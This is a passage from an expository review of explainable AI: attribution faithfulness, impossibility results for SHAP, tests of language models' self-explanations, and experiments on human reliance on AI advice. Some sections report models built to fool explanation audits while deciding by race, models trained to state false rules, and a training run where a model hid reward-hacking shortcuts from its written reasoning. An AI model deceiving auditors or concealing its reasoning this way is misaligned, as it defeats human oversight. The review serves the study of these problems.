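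Language models can also explain other models. In what Kim and colleagues call agentic XAI, a user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model chooses tools such as SHAP or a counterfactual search, runs them and summarises the results. The user does not have to interpret the raw output, but the summary may contain claims that the output does not support. Kim and colleagues' system therefore splits the summary into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and rerunning the original model. If the summary says that a patient's heart rate caused an alert, the system can lower the heart rate in the input and check whether the alert disappears. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits those it cannot settle or marks them as uncertain.

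## Do explanations describe what the model does?

Researchers can test without human subjects whether an explanation faithfully describes what a model did. They can run the model and compare its behaviour with what the explanation implies. They can also build a model around a known rule and check whether an explanation method finds that rule.

### Early failures

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map of which parts of an image influenced its output should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular way of sharpening gradient maps, barely changed. They mostly traced edges in the picture, so a doctor might have seen a crisp outline of the lungs even if the network had learned nothing about pneumonia.

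Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could fool the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The team built models that recognised these records and used an irrelevant input to decide them, while still deciding by race for real people. The explanations often hid the role of race. A hospital that uses these methods to audit a vendor's secret model could be misled in the same way.

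Explanation methods can also give conflicting explanations when nobody is trying to mislead the user. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six popular methods and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most to the same output. This is partly because the methods measure different things. In the earlier two-factor example, factor A had a gradient of 40 and a Shapley value of 30, and both figures were correct. Users need to know what each figure measures.

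### What an attribution implies about similar cases

A nurse who reads that heart rate added 20 points to a patient's predicted risk may assume that a faster heartbeat would raise the predicted risk further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unsafe for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

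- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Four hypothetical sepsis models use only heart rate. The patient's heart rate is 110, and everyone in the comparison group has a heart rate of 70. Predicted risk changes linearly between the values shown.

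| Model | Risk at 70 | Risk at 100 | Risk at 110 | Risk at 120 | Attribution to heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | +20 points |
| B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | +20 points |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% | −20 points |
| D | 30% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0 |

The last column follows from linearity and completeness. Together, they imply that every input except heart rate is assigned zero, because the output does not depend on it. By completeness, the value for heart rate must then be the whole difference between the patient's 30% risk and the comparison group's risk.

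Models A and B receive the same attribution, although a faster heartbeat raises the risk in A and lowers it in B. Models A, C and D behave identically at heart rates between 100 and 120 but receive three different attributions. The attribution in D is zero, yet changing the heart rate by ten beats changes the risk by ten points.

The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by changing only its predictions for cases further away. It follows that someone who sees only the attribution cannot reliably tell a model like A from a model like B. Let p be the lowest probability, across all models in which a faster heartbeat raises the risk, that this person correctly answers "raises". Let q be the lowest probability, across all models in which it lowers the risk, that they correctly answer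 "lowers". The theorem states that:

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "raises" gives 1 + 0, so guessing already reaches the limit.

The proof applies only if the comparison group includes some cases outside the range in question and the type of model is flexible enough to bend as these four do. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but a purely linear model is not, because its slope is the same everywhere and can be read from the attribution.

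Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues drew the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Model D shows why even a value of zero does not establish that a rule had no effect.

Because p and q describe the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B or C, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.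 They compared this with what a user would have inferred from the attribution about whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image results are weaker evidence because the inputs were single pixels, and few users need to know what one pixel does. The networks were also small. Even so, the results on tabular data show that the problem arises in ordinary trained models as well as in specially constructed ones.

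### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. A hospital can find out whether a slightly faster heartbeat would raise this patient's predicted risk by running the model at heart rates of 105, 110 and 115. Those three runs distinguish model A from model B, and they require no access to the model's internals.

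The number of runs depends on the question. Suppose an assessor suspects that a pneumonia model responds to a watermark on X-rays. The assessor wants to know whether changing one watermark pixel by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, an effect of that size cannot be confined to a very narrow range of pixel values. An assessor who tries n values at random will find it with a probability of at least:

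1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries have a 92% chance. The test never gives a false positive. For ten pixels that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of success takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

An assessor has to suspect the watermark before testing it, so an attribution can still be useful for suggesting what to test.

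### Certifying the explanation

Shapley values for neural networks are usually estimates, and a single run of the usual software does not show how far off they may be. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits instead. The software starts with all combinations of inputs in one group and passes ranges of numbers through the network's layers to work out the highest and lowest outputs that any combination could produce. It then splits the group into combinations that include a chosen input and those that leave it out, which narrows the ranges. If it keeps splitting for long enough, the limits meet at the exact Shapley value.

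The standard exact method, which tries every combination, ran out of memory above 20 inputs. The new method found exact values for a network with 25 inputs in about five minutes. For a network with 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to find each value to within 10% of the network's output. But it failed to find tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, and a hospital model with 150 variables is much larger than any network tested. Exact Shapley values are still complete and linear, so Bilodeau's theorem applies to them. Certifying that the values were calculated correctly therefore does not make the nurse's inference about a faster heartbeat any safer.

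Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying that a model's explanations are stable, in addition to the usual checks on its predictions. In their experiment with Telegram messages, they summarised which words the classifier relied on and measured how far this profile moved from a reference version, with 0 meaning no change. When the training data shrank from 4,000 messages to 300, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Conformal coverage with 300 messages was still 91%, above its 90% target, so a check on coverage alone would have passed a model whose explanations depended heavily on which messages it was trained on.

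When the news changed over time, the opposite happened, and coverage fell while the profile hardly moved. The two checks therefore detect different problems, but a stable explanation may not be faithful. For example, a guided backpropagation map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised is stable, but it does not depend on what the network learned.

### Recovering a planted rule

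*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation methods on language models trained to follow known rules. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a particular car. Each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of ten listed fields, such as colour or horsepower. A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule, another third learned to state a false rule based on unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

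The investigator was also a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten inputs with the copy's answers, plus one explanation method's output for those inputs, and wrote a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The percentages are the share of GPT-4.1's predictions that matched the copy's answers.

| Information added to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
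|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Reading a copy's explanation worked better than any method of examining the model's internals when the explanation was true, but slightly worse than having no explanation when it was false. Relevance patching, which refines the gradient approach by passing a relevance score back through the network, helped by about four to six points in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

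Gradient methods were better at finding which fields mattered than at showing how the copies used them. Zhong and colleagues scored each guessed rule from 0 to 100 for naming the right fields and no others. Where the copies had learned no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. With four-field rules, it raised the score from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A guess can correctly name horsepower and colour as the fields a rule uses and still get the horsepower threshold wrong, or the way the two fields combine.

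The researchers also examined why the other methods failed. In the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. It explained about 2% or less for the methods based on sparse autoencoders and for a method that reads words out of the network's middle layers. Some of these scores mostly reflected which field the model was reading, whether or not the model used that field to decide.

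Looking inside the model gave only a modest benefit, even with the best method. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without looking inside the model, scored between 76% and 79%. The program had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

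These were small models with short artificial rules, and the investigator could not choose which ten inputs to see. Larger models may represent their rules differently. But the simple rules and the list of field names should have made the task easier than auditing a real system.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

Tests of commercial language models' explanations have to rely on behaviour, because nobody deliberately built in the rules these models follow. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

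1. A model received a short profile, such as that of a patient with chest pain, and gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers found a second real profile that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, saw the first answer and guessed how the tested model would answer the second profile.
4. The predictor guessed again after reading the explanation.

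The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and five different predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10/30, or 33%.

Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. Averaged over the models, the gain was 43% on diabetes and 6% on moral dilemmas. Among the smallest models, explanations improved with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently at different times. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

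A good explanation might help a predictor merely because it sounds sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only two to four percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it went from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop is evidence that a model's explanation carries some information about that particular model. But explanations from other families still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictor learned was how a capable model would probably reason about the question.

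Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to make the car swerve into the men.

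Rates like these would matter in a hospital, where a nurse cannot tell from the text which explanations are misleading. Mayne and colleagues point out that their measure is an average and may not be enough for uses that require worst-case guarantees. They also tested models that had no obvious incentive to hide anything.

### Written reasoning

Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when their predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. But written reasoning can omit what led the model to its answer, and training can make these omissions worse.

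Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a good score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then wrote about shortcuts less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave them out of its reasoning.

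Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model used than of what it ignored. A reviewer has good grounds to investigate if the reasoning lists a patient's postcode as a factor, but cannot conclude that the model ignored the postcode just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Testing an explanation claim by claim

Kim and colleagues tested their system, which uses a language model to explain another model and checks each draft explanation against the model being explained. They measured how much more faithful this check made the explanations. They trained three AI players for a survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The system then answered 41 questions about why a player had acted as it did or what it would do next.

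A language model derived five predictions from each answer, such as what the player would do if it had no iron. To score the answer, the researchers made each change in the game, ran the player and counted how many predictions came true. Explanations scored 0.46 with claim testing and 0.17 without it. A dashboard that displayed the output of several explanation methods scored 0.20. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and revise it without running any tests scored only 0.18, so the improvement came from checking claims against the player.

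Fluency ratings were 0.96 or higher for every version that used a language model, including those whose predictions mostly failed. Testing the explanations raised token use per question from 15,000 to about 39,000. Even the tested explanations produced more wrong predictions than right ones, but a true statement can lead to a wrong prediction, so this does not mean that half their statements were false. The study had no human readers, and models from a single family wrote and scored the explanations.

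The same study found a flaw in more familiar tests. On three well-known datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier's workings scored 0.74, more than the full system's 0.70, because it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. The researchers then removed the most important input from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while the full system's average hardly changed. An explanation can therefore appear faithful in a test simply because the model behaves as anyone would expect, although explanations are most needed when it behaves unexpectedly.

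### From the model to the world

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of an accurate model does not show how the world works. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines what causes the outcomes, so improving the scores on both tests cannot reveal those causes.

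The asthma rule is an example. The additive model predicted deaths well and its graph showed exactly how it used asthma, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

Oh and Jin accept that a reliable record is reason enough to believe a model's predictions. A hospital, for example, may act on a well-tested sepsis alert without knowing the mechanism. They object when someone infers from "the model relied on heart rate" that "heart rate is driving this patient's illness", and perhaps tries to treat the sepsis by slowing the heart. They allow that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, if it fits existing knowledge or if someone can test it. They do not say how much corroboration is enough.

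### Which claims each kind of explanation can support

Claims about the world need evidence from outside the model, whichever explanation method produced them. Claims about the model are safest when someone has checked them by running it. An assessor can use any of these explanations to decide what to test, but the evidence in an assurance case should be the test results.

| Explanation | Claim about the model that it can support | Claim that needs further evidence |
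|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | How it treats any case | None, if the reader can follow the whole calculation |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients | How the gap between this output and the baseline divides among the inputs | How the output would respond to a change in an input |
| Gradients and LIME | Which inputs the output is sensitive to near this case | What larger changes or combinations of changes would do |
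| Counterfactuals and edited inputs | What it does with the exact inputs that someone tried | What it does with other inputs |
| Features and circuits | What information is present inside it, and which parts affect the output when researchers alter them | What rule it follows in new cases |
| A language model's explanation or written reasoning | How it will probably treat similar cases | That nothing else influenced the answer |

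## Laboratory experiments on explanations and reliance

In a typical laboratory experiment on AI explanations, people recruited online answer a question, see an AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. Researchers randomly assign them to different versions of the advice, for example with or without an explanation, and compare the groups' results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines 74 studies of people working with AI. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practising beforehand or being told which answers were right.

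### What explanations add to advice

Adding explanations to an AI's advice improves people's decisions only slightly, on average. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles that compared the share of correct decisions between separate groups of people. To combine results from different tasks, Haag expressed each difference between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores vary.

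People who had advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. The two comparisons use different sets of studies, so the figures cannot simply be subtracted, but most of the benefit evidently came from the advice.

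Even one point may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment and dropping participants after the experiment begins. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no benefit.

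The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still be moderately helpful or harmful.

The small average does not seem to result mainly from large gains in some studies offsetting large losses in others, because removing five unusual results eliminated most of the variation between studies and left the average at 0.10. However, Haag measured accuracy, which can also rise because people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right.

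### People and AI together

People who use an AI's advice can be more accurate than people working alone, yet no more accurate than the AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, 67% of initial answers were correct. Across the whole experiment, 73% of final answers were correct, the same as the AI's accuracy.

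Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, in the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues later re-analysed. Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence displays changed the overall result.

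Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They compared "synergy" between studies that gave participants the right answer after each case and studies that did not. Synergy is the performance of people and AI together minus that of the better of the two alone, measured in standard deviations. If the statistical model is right, each credible interval below has a 95% probability of containing the true average.

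| Experimental conditions | Results pooled | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy. Explanations with feedback were associated with positive synergy, but this estimate is much less certain because it is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero. When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

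This evidence is correlational. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned some participants to receive it and others not to. The studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more suitable participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other study characteristics, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

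Feedback also has to be informative. In three studies with detailed data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when the cases contained useful clues. In a hospital, feedback may be late or ambiguous. For example, a nurse who treats a patient after a sepsis alert may never learn whether that patient would have developed sepsis without treatment.

### Confidence displays

A confidence score is more directly relevant than most explanations to whether someone should follow an AI's advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how accurate and misleading confidence labels affected 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had five answer options, and people in a pilot study got only about 26% right without help. A simulated AI gave the right answer to half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low.

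The researchers called the confidence calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on puzzles with calibrated confidence, and by 2 points (0 to 4) on puzzles with miscalibrated confidence.

Miscalibrated confidence made participants more likely to abandon a right answer to follow wrong advice, and more likely to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. The study measured both errors with scores based on odds, where higher values mean more bias. The first error scored 0.46 with miscalibrated confidence and 0.14 with calibrated confidence, and the second scored 6.29 and 0.54. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice, and this difference was larger than the one between calibrated and miscalibrated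 advice.

The 20-point gain is probably larger than a calibrated model would produce in practice. A calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, but the "calibrated" labels in this experiment had no such exceptions, so they were an almost perfect guide to which advice to follow. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

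A language model's answer can contain several claims of varying reliability, so designers must also choose whether to show uncertainty for the whole answer or for parts of it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

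None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a score for each step clicked the links in the answers about 40% less often, and searched the web about a quarter less often, than those with no display. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, although the model was often overconfident when it was wrong.

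### Warnings about an AI's weaknesses

Experiments that tried to prevent over-reliance by telling people where an AI is weak have had mixed results. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task. A larger study of lay people judging medical images found a much smaller effect.

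In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 UK adults each rated an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, one of each, or none.

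The warning affected people's ratings of individual predictions inconsistently and had no clear effect on their general trust in the system. It made a difference mainly in comparison with the group that had seen no examples, and it hardly mattered whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

One likely reason is that the warning did not help people identify errors. Knowing that a rotated photograph might get a different score does not tell someone whether the score for this photograph is wrong. People's calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses.

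Ventura and colleagues suggest that the cases people saw mattered more for calibration than what they had learned beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introductory information added about 3%. But part of this gap comes from how calibration is measured. Someone who always gives a trust rating of 70% will look well calibrated if the AI gets 70% of their cases right and badly calibrated if it gets 50%. The two factors explained similar shares of the variation in the ratings themselves, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

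The study measured trust, not reliance, so it does not show whether the warning would have changed what people did. Participants also barely distinguished between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Their ratings of the three correlated at 0.87 to 0.93.

### Answering first and forced deliberation

Some designs, called "cognitive forcing" measures, try to make people think before they accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures that made people wait for the advice, let them choose whether to see it, or asked them to commit to an answer first. Committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance more than seeing an explanation did. Answering first also improved performance in another experiment, and in a third it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI.

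By contrast, in an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who answered before seeing the prediction as for those who saw it immediately. The experiment randomly assigned 298 people to one of these two conditions, and either to see an explanation or not. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

People seemed more open to the advice after working on the case themselves, whereas Spillner and colleagues had expected careless participants who answered first to keep their original answer. The result rests on only four wrong predictions out of 15, and participants were lay people in an imaginary student support office, so it does not refute the earlier experiments. It does show that answering first cannot be assumed to protect against bad advice.

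Explanations also affected reported trust differently in the two designs. People given an explanation reported slightly higher trust than those without one if they answered first (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), but slightly lower trust if they saw the prediction immediately (3.09 against 3.25).

These findings are a problem for reliance measures that require people to answer before seeing the advice, because asking for that first answer may change how they respond to the advice. Results from these measures may not carry over to work in which the advice comes first, as it usually does with a sepsis alert.

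A pause after the advice appears is another way to encourage deliberation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) made people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer when they had just reported high trust in the AI. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the software instead spent ten seconds displaying a message that the AI was thinking before it revealed the advice. This delay had no clear benefit.

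### Explanations adapted to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also changed the explanations according to how much people trusted the AI. Participants answered 30 questions. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The next piece of advice came with reasons to believe it if trust was below 5, and with reasons why it might be wrong if trust was above 8.

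In the main experiments, 30 lay people per condition answered science questions and 20 doctors per condition made diagnoses with help from a simulated AI. Adapting the explanations when trust was low or high reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Showing the same kind of explanation every time was less effective and sometimes increased it, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully or saw too many persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

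Another experiment on science questions used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of a simulated AI. The figures cover cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| Measure | Ordinary advice | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

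Some of these large improvements may not come from the explanations' content. In the main experiments, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which is itself a form of forced deliberation. The analysis also compares only moments when trust was low or high. Because the explanations could change later trust, the mix of people at those moments may have differed between conditions.

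The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at each moment. When Srinivasan and Thomason grouped cases by the latest trust rating, the average rate of switching to the AI's answer correlated strongly with trust (0.80 to 0.95). Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between each person's trust score and how often they agreed with the AI. The higher figures are based on averages over many cases, which smooth out differences between people, so they do not show that a trust score reliably predicts what one person will do.

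Asking people to rate their trust after every alert would also be impractical in a hospital or control room. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers and outcomes instead. Their best estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5, and no method reliably detected moments of low or high trust.

### Why the results conflict

Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 experiments in their review by effect on appropriate reliance. Seven reported an improvement, five reported a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect. The measures that helped included cognitive forcing and second opinions. Explanations based on examples or input features made no difference, nor did displays of the AI's uncertainty. The finding for each measure rests on only one to three experiments, so a single new result could change it.

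One reason for the disagreement is the effort needed to check advice. Raees and Papangelis say people weigh this effort against what they would gain from a correct answer. Someone labelling the mood of a stranger's tweet has very little reason to look for mistakes, unlike someone who asks an AI to review an email to their boss. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that people who put more effort into checking were less complacent about wrong recommendations. It also found that explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

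Payment affects how much reason participants have to study an explanation. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3 regardless of accuracy, so participants could save time by accepting the advice. For the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason paid $1 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Someone who got all 30 right would earn $4 instead of $1, which gave participants a clear reason to study the explanations. The experiments also differed in whether participants received feedback, so payment alone cannot explain the difference in their results.

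People also tend to rely more on AI when they lack expertise, especially as a task becomes more complex. Searching for other evidence does not always help. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking the medical answers carefully on the web and being very confident in the results, but got only half of them right.

In some experiments, nobody could have told which advice was wrong. Jessica Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that many studies do not give participants enough information to work out the right answer, so even an ideal decision maker would make mistakes. Researchers who attribute all such mistakes to human bias will underestimate people's judgement.

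Spillner's experiment had a related weakness. The researchers chose the AI's four errors at random, so participants could not learn what kind of case the AI found difficult. Each explanation highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction, so if the AI wrongly predicted that a student would drop out, participants saw the strongest evidence for dropping out. These explanations could not warn participants about an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that can.

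### What lay participants cannot show

Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the average experiment had about 309 participants. Such large groups are easy to recruit online and make it possible to detect small effects. But nearly half of the studies used tasks that did not match the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

Expertise affects what a person can learn from an explanation. A radiologist who sees that an AI based a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lungs knows that something is wrong, but a lay person may not. The small average benefit that Haag found could therefore understate the benefit to experts, or overstate it if experts already know what the explanation shows. Romeo and Conti add that explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced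 professionals who know little about AI.

A short online session also cannot reproduce the consequences of a decision or the habits people form over months of using a system. Participants do not have to justify their answers to colleagues, and no patient goes untreated if they misjudge a case.

The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than many systems in high-assurance use would be. It was wrong in 27% of Spillner's cases and in half of those used by Fregosi and colleagues. Researchers need frequent errors because, if the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, only about a quarter of participants would see an error in 30 cases (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%). But Romeo and Conti report that people often stop examining a system's output critically once they consider it highly reliable. An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time may therefore not predict well how an operator will react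 to the first error in months.

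## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians, unlike most participants in online experiments, can judge an explanation against what they know about disease. Explanations might therefore protect clinicians from bad advice even though they do little for lay people.

### Heat maps of a biased model

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas of each X-ray that had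 most influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Participants' accuracy was 73.0% without help and changed as follows.

| Source of predictions | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
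|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are consistent with no effect and with recovery of more than half of the loss, but they fit a full recovery poorly.

This was close to an ideal case for explanations, because the model had a gross fault and the heat maps directly highlighted it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. A heat map over the bones shows which part of the image the model used, but a doctor still has to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age. The participants were not radiologists, who might have made that connection more often, but they were the kind of staff who would see such predictions on a ward.

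### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

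| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
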